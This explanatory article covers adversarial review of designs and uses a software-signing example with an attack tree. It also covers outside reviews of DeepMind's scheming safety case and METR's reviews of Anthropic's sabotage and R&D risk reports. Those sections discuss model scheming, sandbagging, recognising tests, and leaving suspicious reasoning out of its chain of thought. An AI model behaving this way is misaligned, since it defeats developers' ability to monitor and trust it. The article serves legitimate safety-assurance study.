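# Adversarial Review of Technical Designs: Finding Weaknesses, Judging Objections and Testing the Answers

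## What adversarial review of a design is

In an adversarial review of a security or safety design, the reviewers' task is to show that the design fails. The reviewers may be people or AI systems, and they work before anyone relies on the design, often while it is still a document or an early prototype. Engineers call these reviewers a red team. The practice goes by various names and is used to review ciphers, voting machines, nuclear plants, aircraft and the safety measures of AI developers.

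*Red Teaming for Program Managers* (Robbins, Clem and colleagues, 2007), a course run by the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, defines red teaming as "authorized, adversary-based assessment for defensive purposes". It calls a system secure if it works as intended, and only as intended, even when an adversary tries to make it do otherwise. A reviewer can therefore judge a system's security only against a particular adversary, given what that adversary knows and can do. The course says designers make poor reviewers of their own work because people find what they look for, and because "You Can't Say Your Baby is Ugly". A red team doesn't need a working system, and Robbins and colleagues write that the greatest benefits often come from assessing prototypes or even early design documents. That is a practitioners' judgement rather than a measured result, but changing a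 document does cost less than rebuilding a product.

### An example: signing software updates

Suppose a company sends out updates to software that runs on a million customers' computers. Each computer installs an update only if the update carries a valid digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but that anyone can check. Whoever gets a malicious file signed can take over a million machines. To prevent this, the company's engineers plan a signing service that keeps the secret key on one server. A developer uploads an update, two of the company's ten release managers log in with their passwords and approve it, and the server signs the file.

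That plan is the design, and nobody has written any code yet. The engineers state its goal in one sentence: "No one person can get an update signed alone." This is the top claim, the single statement that the review tests. They also write a threat model, the list of adversaries, abilities and accidents that the design should withstand. Theirs includes a dishonest release manager and an outsider who has stolen one manager's password, but not two managers who conspire.

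A reviewer reads the plan and raises an objection, a stated reason why the design may fail. The reviewer points out that a dishonest manager who watches a colleague type a password can log in twice, once under each name, and approve an update alone. Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues warn in *Avoiding the top 10 software security design flaws* (2014) that where a policy requires two people to authorize something, the designers must make sure the two are distinct, and that passwords are not enough for this. The engineers respond with a mitigation, a change that removes a weakness or reduces its harm. Each manager will now carry a small hardware key and plug it in to approve an update.

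Two managers who conspire can still sign whatever they like, even though the threat model leaves them out. The company could demand three approvals, but it decides that the added protection does not justify the delay, and it records its decision and reasons. Conspiracy is now a residual risk, meaning a known weakness that the company has assessed and openly accepted.

### Design flaws and implementation bugs

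The password problem is a design flaw, because one person could approve twice even if a programmer built the service exactly as planned. Now suppose that the design is sound but the code treats "J.Smith" and "j.smith" as two different managers. One person can again approve twice, this time because of an implementation bug. The damage is the same, but correcting the code fixes only the bug, because the flaw is in the design itself.

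Arce and colleagues, in a 2014 report for a centre that the IEEE Computer Society set up to draw attention to design, describe a flaw as a mistake or oversight "at the design level", often much subtler than a coding slip. *Insecure Design*, an entry in the OWASP foundation's list of leading software risks, makes the same distinction. A secure design can still acquire bugs when somebody builds it, but even perfect implementation cannot fix an insecure design, because its designers never created the control that would have stopped the attack. The category remains in the list's 2025 edition, as MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A06:2025* records. The share of security problems that come from flaws is less certain. Gary McGraw, a co-author of the 2014 report, told ADTmag in *Bugs Are Bad, But So Are Flaws* (2014) that "half of the problem is a design problem", which is best read as an experienced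 person's estimate.

Reviewing a design on paper can expose a missing control, misplaced trust, or parts that undermine one another. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) that a system can be vulnerable even if each component is secure, and that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components by adding the right controls. But a paper review cannot catch mistakes made later, such as typing errors, or establish that the builders will follow the plan. Peter Wilkinson, an official in the Australian government's offshore safety section, wrote in *Safety Cases* (2002) that inspectors in heavy industry often find poor installations with flattering documents, and well-run installations whose documents make them look worse than they are.

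Testing a finished product catches bugs, and it can catch design flaws when a tester runs into their consequences. A successful break-in is also harder to dispute than a paragraph in a report. But by then, fixing a flaw may mean rebuilding the product. Testing is also incomplete, because a failed attack is evidence only about the kinds of attack the testers could mount. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank that hires a red team to break into its vault. A team with lockpicks and rope can test the doors, but it will learn very little about whether a smooth talker could persuade an employee to open the vault. If that was the bank's main worry, the team's failure to break in would be falsely reassuring.

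### From war games to penetration studies

The "red" in "red team" comes from war games. In *Kriegsspiel*, the Prussian army's early nineteenth-century tabletop game, blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union, and the US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s.

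People in computing took up the practice when several users began to share one machine. Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) told a conference in 1967 that designers had to treat users' programs as hostile. Researchers at RAND were already carrying out penetration studies for the government, in which they tried to get around a computer's security controls. MacKenzie and Pottinger's *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997) describes two later reports. In 1970, a task force under RAND's Willis Ware reported that operating systems were too large and complex for anyone to test every possible condition. Two years later, a US Air Force panel under James Anderson noted that "tiger teams", as red teams were then called, had succeeded whenever they tried to defeat the controls of existing systems. The panel thought patching the holes would be expensive and probably futile, so it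 proposed a different design that put the security functions in a small core, the "security kernel", beneath the rest of the operating system.

In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), Paul Karger and Roger Schell looked back at the Air Force's evaluation of Multics, an operating system more secure than its contemporaries. They judged that showing an attacker could subvert the system's protection with malicious software mattered more than any single flaw. The signing service faces a similar risk. If someone tampers with the tools that build the update, two honest managers may approve a file whose contents neither understands. The top claim would still be true, but the attacker would have compromised the customers' machines.

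Cryptographers went furthest in making such attacks public. A cipher is mostly a mathematical specification, which anyone can study without a finished product. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for candidates for a new standard cipher, published the fifteen it accepted and invited the world's cryptographers to break them. It chose Rijndael, which had withstood the attacks and became the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001. This openness was not an obvious choice. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe friction within the NSA between the secretive tradition of codebreaking and the more academic field of computer security, where some people asked why a system needed secret details if its security had been proved.

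### What "red teaming" means in AI

In AI, red-teaming usually has a narrower meaning. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the automated form, which has three components: an attack model that writes prompts, a target model that responds, and a judge model that decides whether the responses are unacceptable. Of the 23 AI red-teaming tools CSET examined, 18 ran tests directly against a model and the other five helped testers do so, for instance by generating prompts. Such tools can't test a design that exists only on paper, because there is no model to run the tests against.

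There is a good reason for some of this. A reviewer can work out what the signing service will do from its rules, but a large AI model has to be probed because, as Sinha and colleagues note, models succeed and fail in ways that people do not predict, and their inner workings are largely opaque. Other reasons are weaker. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), current practice favours risks that are easy to measure, that fit regulatory requirements or that have caused a public controversy. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues studied six exercises, most of them by AI companies, and found that participants short of time sometimes kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to provoke. They concluded that offering red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater".

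The critics agree that probing a model is not enough, but they disagree about what red-teaming should restore. Majumdar and colleagues want the critical thinking that precedes a product. Their red team would start when a project is still an idea, asking whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do. They complain that cybersecurity turned a collaborative exercise into a strictly adversarial one. Sinha and colleagues treat imitation of a real adversary as the defining feature of red-teaming. They want AI developers to adopt more of cybersecurity's methods because attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether that is the model or the ordinary software around it. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the AI papers reported the planning stage before an engagement, and none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component.

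Official usage does not settle the matter. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines a red team as one that rigorously challenges an organisation's "plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions", and reserves the term "red cell" for a group that plays the enemy. Some people also think AI differs so much from other software that applying cybersecurity's habits would give a young field the wrong structure.

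Still, the case for looking beyond the model is persuasive, largely because some weaknesses in models have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2025 that more than a decade of research on adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a classifier misreads them, had led to little progress on robustness. They advise engineers to choose designs that do not depend on a perfectly secure model. A reviewer can often tell from a diagram whether a design depends on one, before anyone has connected the model to anything.

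### What an assurance case looks like

Safety engineering came to adversarial review differently, through the written argument. *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) traces the idea to the aftermath of the Windscale accident of the late 1950s, the United Kingdom's most serious nuclear power accident. British law has required nuclear plants to hold a licence since 1965, and a standard licence condition requires a safety case. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 men in 1988. Safety cases also had an important role in British railways and civil aviation by 2011, when experts reviewed the practice for Sujan, Habli and colleagues' *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (2016).

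The operator of the plant or railway writes the case, and a regulator or independent assessor challenges it. Wilkinson thought most of the benefit came from writing the case. While preparing its case, one offshore operator noticed long stretches of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on changes.

A safety case is a kind of assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes the usual form as a hierarchy in which a top claim rests on subclaims and the lowest subclaims rest on evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes scope as another necessary part, since a system can only be safe enough for a particular use. Here is a small case for the signing service, with objections a reviewer might raise.

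| Claim | Support | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: no one person can get an update signed alone | The three subclaims below | The subclaims do not cover changes to the server's own software |
| The server signs a file only after two approvals of that same file | The written approval procedure | An administrator could lower the number of approvals to one |
| The two approvals come from different people | The register of hardware keys | A manager could borrow a key from a colleague's desk |
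| Nobody can use the signing key outside the server | The certificate for the chip that stores the key | The company may hold a backup copy of the key |

Safety engineers call an objection a defeater once a reviewer has recorded it in the case and linked it to the part it challenges. A defeater may challenge a claim, a piece of evidence or, as in the table's top row, the step from the subclaims to the top claim.

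It is uncertain how well safety cases work. Sujan and colleagues report criticism that they have encouraged a "tick-box" attitude and so contributed to accidents. *Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners believe they do. An assurance case does at least give reviewers a specific argument to challenge.

### The path of an objection

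Every objection goes through the same stages. Someone finds it, by methodical search or by luck, and reviewers then judge whether it is substantive. The objection "Approvals will be slow on busy days" may be true of the signing service, but it does not make the top claim false. "An administrator could lower the number of approvals to one" is substantive, because if it is true, the top claim is false.

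Next the reviewers rank the substantive objections, since they can rarely investigate all of them at once. This sorting by substance and urgency is called triage. The design's defenders then try to answer the objections. If they show that an objection is false, perhaps because the server's hardware fixes the number of approvals at two, it is refuted. If the objection turns out to be true, it is sustained, and either the design or the claim has to change.

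Finally, the reviewers close the objection under their rules for an adequate answer, or the organisation accepts the residual risk. Majumdar and colleagues say that organisations need not address every risk a red team identifies, but that someone should check that each fix has not created a new problem. For example, managers will lose the hardware keys, so someone in the company must be able to issue replacements, and a person who can issue one in a colleague's name can approve an update twice.

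## What reviewers need before they can start

Reviewers can't show that a design fails until its designers have said what it is supposed to do. Suppose the company in the signing example had written "The signing service is secure" as its top claim. If a reviewer reported that one manager could borrow a colleague's hardware key, the engineers could reply that they never meant to protect against that. If another reviewer found nothing wrong, nobody could say what the search had ruled out. The two sides therefore have to settle six things before the review starts.

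| What to settle | An answer for the signing service | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact top claim | No one person can get an update signed alone | Designers can escape any objection by reinterpreting their promise |
| What counts as failure | A valid signature on a file that two different managers did not approve, even if no customer installs it | The two sides argue about whether a successful attack matters |
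| The boundary of the system | The server, the approval software, the hardware keys and the desk that issues replacement keys | Nobody examines the parts that each side thinks belong to someone else |
| Its environment | Ten managers, some of whom work from home | Reviewers judge the design under conditions it will never meet |
| The threat model | One dishonest manager, or an outsider with one manager's password | Designers can rule out an attacker after the attack has worked |
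| How long the claim holds | Until the company changes the approval software or the way it issues keys | People apply an old verdict to a new design |

The boundary is easy to get wrong. For example, a desk that issues replacement keys is part of a signing service but hardly looks like it. The last row matters most for products that change often, because a company may keep citing a favourable review long after replacing what the reviewers examined.

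AI developers seldom give reviewers this much to work with. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wrote that AI companies do not make structured, standardized claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She worried that talk of "auditing" is therefore premature. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because it published an argument with an explicit top claim, which an outside team then tried to review.

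### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

DeepMind's 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro concerned scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. The company argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims.

The argument has two premises. The first is that, to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind supported the first with published literature and its own threat modelling, and the second with tests on tasks that stood in for the real abilities.

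*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people reviewed the safety case, each working about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the intent of the top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

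After background reading on safety cases, each reviewer read DeepMind's paper alone and noted concerns. The team then examined the argument's scope and logic, with two members taking one premise each and criticising each other's findings. They built their own model of the system, brainstormed ways it could cause severe harm, and worked out four of these in detail. Some members weighed the test results while others looked for counter-examples and checked the cited literature. Finally, the team wrote three structured arguments against relying on the case.

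### What the reviewers had to supply themselves

Barrett and colleagues could not tell exactly what DeepMind's top claim covered because the paper did not define "severe harm". Elsewhere, DeepMind had described severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and had said that society should decide which harms qualify. The reviewers answered that until society agrees on a definition, the company has to state its own. To proceed with the review, they counted an incident as severe if it caused losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

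The boundary was also unclear. "Gemini 2.5 Pro" could mean the language model alone or the model with its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. The difference matters to a reviewer because a model with tools can act on other computers. DeepMind described the environment as "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and is responsible for Android, Chrome and Search. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the threat model included a person misusing a scheming model, or harm from an ordinary mistake.

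The case also had no clear expiry date. DeepMind set its alert thresholds so that if one model stayed below them, the company could assume that any model it built before the next regular test would too. The reviewers objected that developers deliberately improve some of the abilities being tested, such as situational awareness, because they make a model more useful. They wanted DeepMind to specify what behaviour would show that the case no longer held.

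DeepMind had not published an analysis of how strict the safety case needed to be, so the reviewers made their own. Like car engineers classifying hazards, they asked how severe the harm could be, how exposed people would be to it, and how well anyone could control it. They concluded that the case called for rigorous safety engineering.

But part of that conclusion depends on the reviewers' own guesses. Exposure is high if employees across Google use the model in important products, and much lower if only one research team uses it. The reviewers write that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. Instead, they spent part of their four person-months writing material that DeepMind may already have had.

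### Can a supervised employee cause severe harm?

DeepMind claimed, by analogy with employees, that a scheming model would need exceptional stealth. It argued that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under comparable oversight would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do so. DeepMind labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found no worked examples or formal threat modelling, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company.

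They offered two counter-examples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases somebody had access to a powerful system and the ordinary controls failed, without anybody needing a talent for deception.

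Only the CrowdStrike outage meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of their $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were also accidents, and DeepMind could argue that sabotage takes skill that accidents don't, because a saboteur has to make a harmful change look innocent. The CrowdStrike outage still refutes the premise as DeepMind stated it, since people under ordinary oversight caused severe harm. It doesn't show how much stealth a saboteur would need, but one faulty update did the damage, so "as much as the most skilled humans" looks like a poor guess.

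The reviewers also found little support for the claim that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness. DeepMind said expert consensus supported the claim and cited two works. The reviewers thought these works showed at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, which does not establish that severe harm requires a minimum level of it.

### How strongly the tests supported the claim

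To weigh DeepMind's tests, the reviewers asked whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a model without much stealth fails a stealth test 95% of the time. If a stealthy model would fail only 5% of the time, the ratio is 19, and a failure is strong evidence that the model lacks stealth. But a stealthy model might fail half the time, perhaps because the test is unlike real work or because the model underperforms on purpose. The ratio is then 1.9, and a failure is only weak evidence.

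These figures are invented. Barrett and colleagues published no numbers, because any probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They used five verbal ratings, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, and considered whether the tests suited the ability in question, whether the model had clearly done badly on them, and whether the results would carry over to real use.

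The two reviewers rated the evidence "moderate" for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, and "weak" for the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. The tests of situational awareness received the same two ratings. The safety case depends on the claims about deployment, so the "weak" ratings are the ones that matter. These ratings are still informed opinions, and the reviewers said that weighing the evidence had made them look at it from different angles but that they could not use the results directly.

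### Arguing for the opposite conclusion

The three arguments the team wrote at the end are counter-cases. A counter-case has the structure of an assurance case, but its top claim is that the design fails or that the evidence for it is inadequate. A reviewer of the signing service might write one with the top claim "One person can get an update signed alone". Its subclaims could be that a clerk can issue a replacement key in a manager's name, that nobody tells the manager, and that the server accepts the new key at once. Each might look minor in a list of objections, but together they describe an attack, and the engineers can see that it fails if any one of them is false.

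In their first counter-case, Barrett and colleagues argue that DeepMind's tests could not establish that the model lacked the dangerous abilities. The tests of situational awareness covered a narrow range, and the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested. DeepMind also had no proof that the model had not been sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. More generally, the reviewers object that the tests recorded what the model did on particular tasks, while the claim was about what it could do. Drawing on experience in safety-critical industries, they argue that tests of a model's outward behaviour can never be enough on their own for such a high-stakes decision.

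The counter-case about human oversight expands on several doubts that DeepMind itself had listed. DeepMind compared the model to an employee but didn't describe how anyone would supervise it. An AI system can work faster than an employee and produce more than anyone could read, and its copies may all make the same mistake. The people overseeing it may trust it too readily or grow tired of false alarms.

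The remaining counter-case concerns the lack of evidence about the organisation. In aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, engineers want evidence about the process that produced a product and the organisation that will run it, because they do not consider tests of the product sufficient.

The conclusion of all three counter-cases is that somebody's confidence is unjustified, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm. That is a legitimate result, since the developer must show that its system is safe, but it does little to help a company estimate the danger. The argument about organisations would also apply to almost any safety case that consists mainly of tests on a model, so it is more a proposal for a general standard than a discovery about this case.

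### A research paper or a deployment decision?

The reviewers praised much of DeepMind's work. They thought the claim of inability was clear and spared DeepMind the harder task of proving that a model's aims are good. They called the tests thoughtful, commended the decision to release them publicly, and found DeepMind unusually open about the argument's structure and some of its weaknesses.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to support a deployment decision, and it may have been exploratory research. They still judged it by the standard for a case used to decide on deployment. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson recommends, to counter the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the case.

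This was harsh on some points. A research paper that explores how to write a safety case doesn't need a full set of hazard analyses, and it matters little whether it follows the rules of the reviewers' preferred notation. But whether it was writing a research paper or a full safety case, DeepMind needed to define "severe harm" and support its premise about supervised employees. Barrett and colleagues themselves say the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

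They also credit their method, Assurance 2.0, with revealing the problems. Bloomfield helped devise that method, and no second team reviewed the case without it, so we can't tell how much it contributed. Readers can at least check each objection against DeepMind's published paper, which is often impossible when reviewers have seen confidential material.

### What METR found with access to Anthropic

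METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has repeatedly reviewed reports in which the AI developer Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. It has seen far more information than the DeepMind reviewers did.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of its internal teams, samples of test data, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not reached a worrying level of autonomy. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including one about chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out, so an innocent-looking chain of thought would be weak evidence that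 the model is harmless.

Anthropic first replied that the amount of such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that it may not have been, and revised parts of its report. Outsiders reading the finished report would have had no reason to ask for those details. Some of the answers that METR did not follow up may also have been wrong.

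METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It mainly disagreed about what a model could do without writing anything down. METR argued that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims by something like instinct, or recognise a test without any visible reasoning, which would make good test results less reassuring. METR thought this unlikely to matter much in a model as limited as Opus 4. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original issues no longer appeared.

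METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and had to take them on trust. These estimates bore on whether the new model might be dramatically more capable. METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who had not seen those answers. By the time it published, it had interviewed one, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

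METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed with the conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had two major disagreements with the argument. It thought the model might have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests, especially as people had since seen it misbehave in minor ways that those tests had missed. It also found little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own. Anthropic had relied mainly on a small survey of its employees.

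METR dropped or softened some of its objections because of private correspondence with Anthropic. For instance, Anthropic told METR that one of its own experiments on covert behaviour had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable than the published result suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults. Anthropic's report didn't mention the correspondence, so its readers had no reason to adjust their views in either way.

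In a statement accompanying the review, METR said that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It was reasonable to consider this, but reviewers would not have such evidence before a model's release. METR also reviewed a revised version of the report that it received on March 3, but advised readers to rely on its review of the original. This was good practice, because if METR had published only the later review, the public could not have seen what was wrong with the first version.

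METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed the argument in Anthropic's risk report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR said the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The staff survey was small, its questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to cover the expected changes, but still found the support inadequate.

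### An assessment with most of its evidence removed

By the autumn of 2026, METR had people working inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described their access as similar to that of employees. The company allowed this so that outsiders could examine safety evidence that is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, and publish their conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews.

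In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI's acceleration of its own research was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public wording was literally consistent with that figure, but readers could not tell from it how close the figure was to two.

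In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report, so a reader comparing this verdict with the one from May has to account for that update.

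METR published its own estimate of the acceleration on the same day. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so a reader who saw it might have reached a different conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment had nonetheless led many people to expect powerful AI sooner.

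### Who decides what a reviewer may publish

The DeepMind reviewers were free to publish all their findings, but they had only public documents to work from. METR could discover that a company's answer was wrong, but it needed the company's cooperation and could not always show its evidence. Anyone who wants to review an AI developer's confidential work will face a similar tradeoff between access and freedom to publish, and the terms they agree to will affect what they can find and what they can show.

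The most restrictive term is a right to stop publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published for METR in October, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They had seen only the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had also checked METR's 2025 review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement. METR wrote then that both sides understood the check was meant to prevent leaks, and that it had changed neither the review's conclusions nor its tone.

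These statements are reassuring about the published reviews, but they can't show whether a developer blocked a different review, or whether a reviewer who expected a veto chose milder words from the start. METR has since obtained better terms for some of its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, based on a pilot with several developers, states that the companies had no right to approve the industry-level report. METR also warned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

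Secrecy also makes it harder for other people to check the reviewers' work. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename. This protects the developer but leaves fewer colleagues who could notice a mistake in the reviewers' reasoning.

Reviewers also need to be independent of the developer. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR relies on donations, has a conflict-of-interest policy and took no payment for the 2026 assessment. It accepts free use of companies' models, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied METR's team with equipment and workspace. These benefits are modest. The need for access is probably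 a greater source of pressure, because METR can't do this kind of work without it and a developer that dislikes one review can decline the next.

For material that has to stay secret, Barrett and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the developer states that further evidence exists, explains its part in the argument and, where possible, shows it to trusted outsiders. METR's terms for the November assessment usefully added the right for METR to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. A reviewer should ask for that right before seeing any confidential material, since the developer has less reason to grant it after learning what the reviewer has found.

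## How reviewers search for weaknesses

Once the designers have stated their top claim and threat model, the reviewers look for ways the claim could be false. Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020), in *Threat modeling*, organise this work around four questions from the security engineer Adam Shostack: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team has done enough. Reviewers left to themselves may keep returning to one kind of problem, as some participants did in the AI exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied. Engineers have therefore devised methods that push reviewers to look for other kinds.

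### Guessing at flaws and checking the guesses

Clark Weissman devised the flaw hypothesis method in the early 1970s, when System Development Corporation, an American software company, was trying to break into its clients' computers. His colleague Richard Linde described it in *Operating System Penetration* (1975). In the *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems* (1995), Weissman calls it the earliest and most widely used approach to penetration testing.

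The team first learns how the system is supposed to work. It then lists possible flaws and checks each one. When a guess proves right, the team asks whether the designers made the same mistake elsewhere. Weissman calls these last three steps generation, confirmation and generalisation, and adds elimination, in which somebody repairs the flaw. UC Davis' *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025) teaches much the same steps, but notes that testers usually leave the repair to others.

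Weissman lists ten sources of guesses about weaknesses. Some are obvious, such as past experience with other systems, ways around a control, and coding errors. Reviewers could more easily overlook the parts of the design that the documents leave unclear, the system's state when it is first switched on, its operators' habits, and its development environment.

In the plan for the signing service, ten release managers carry hardware keys, but the plan doesn't specify who registers the keys on the first day. A reviewer might guess that one engineer does it alone and could register an eleventh key under a manager's name. To confirm the guess, the reviewer reads the registration procedure and finds no mention of a second person. Weissman writes that most tests in this method are "thought" experiments with paper and pencil, which is why it suits a design that nobody has built yet.

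The reviewer then looks for other situations with the same underlying mistake, which is that one person can link a key to a name. This could also happen when a manager loses a key, when the company hires a new manager, or when somebody leaves and their account stays open. Fixing only the first-day procedure would not prevent these other cases.

A team can usually think of more possible flaws than it can test. Under ATIS's standard definition of the *flaw hypothesis methodology*, the team ranks these guesses by the probability that the flaw exists, how easily an attacker could exploit it, and how much control the attacker would gain. The team should also record the guesses that turned out to be wrong, so that readers can see which parts of the design it has examined. UC Davis teaches that a penetration study is valuable for its documentation and conclusions, such as whether flaws are endemic,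 and not for whether the break-in succeeded.

Weissman says of his method, "It works. It finds flaws." He had two decades of experience to draw on, but nobody can work out how many flaws a team missed from a list of those it found. The method also depends heavily on who is guessing, because a team that has never thought about lost hardware keys may never write down the most important hypothesis.

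### Working backwards from the attacker's goal

An attack tree gives the guesses a structure. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised the technique in *Attack Trees* (1999). The reviewer writes the attacker's goal at the top, or root, and the different ways to reach it underneath, then breaks each of those down until the steps are small enough to judge. The attacker needs only one of the branches under an OR node, but all of the branches under an AND node.

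Here is a small tree for a dishonest release manager who is acting alone and wants to get a malicious update signed. The manager's own approval costs nothing, and the other costs are invented.

- Get the update signed alone (OR): $500
  - Approve it again under a colleague's name (OR): $500
    - Take a colleague's hardware key and return it unnoticed: $2,000
    - Talk the replacement desk into issuing a key in a colleague's name: $500
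  - Lower the number of approvals to one (AND): $7,000
    - Obtain an administrator's password: $3,000
    - Disable the alert that reports the change: $4,000
  - Use the signing key outside the server (AND): $30,000
    - Steal the backup copy of the key: $10,000
    - Break the encryption on the backup: $20,000

The reviewer fills in the costs at the bottom of the tree first and works upwards. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, since a sensible attacker will choose that one, and the cost of an AND node is the sum of its branches. The root is an OR node with branches costing $500, $7,000 and $30,000, so the attack costs $500.

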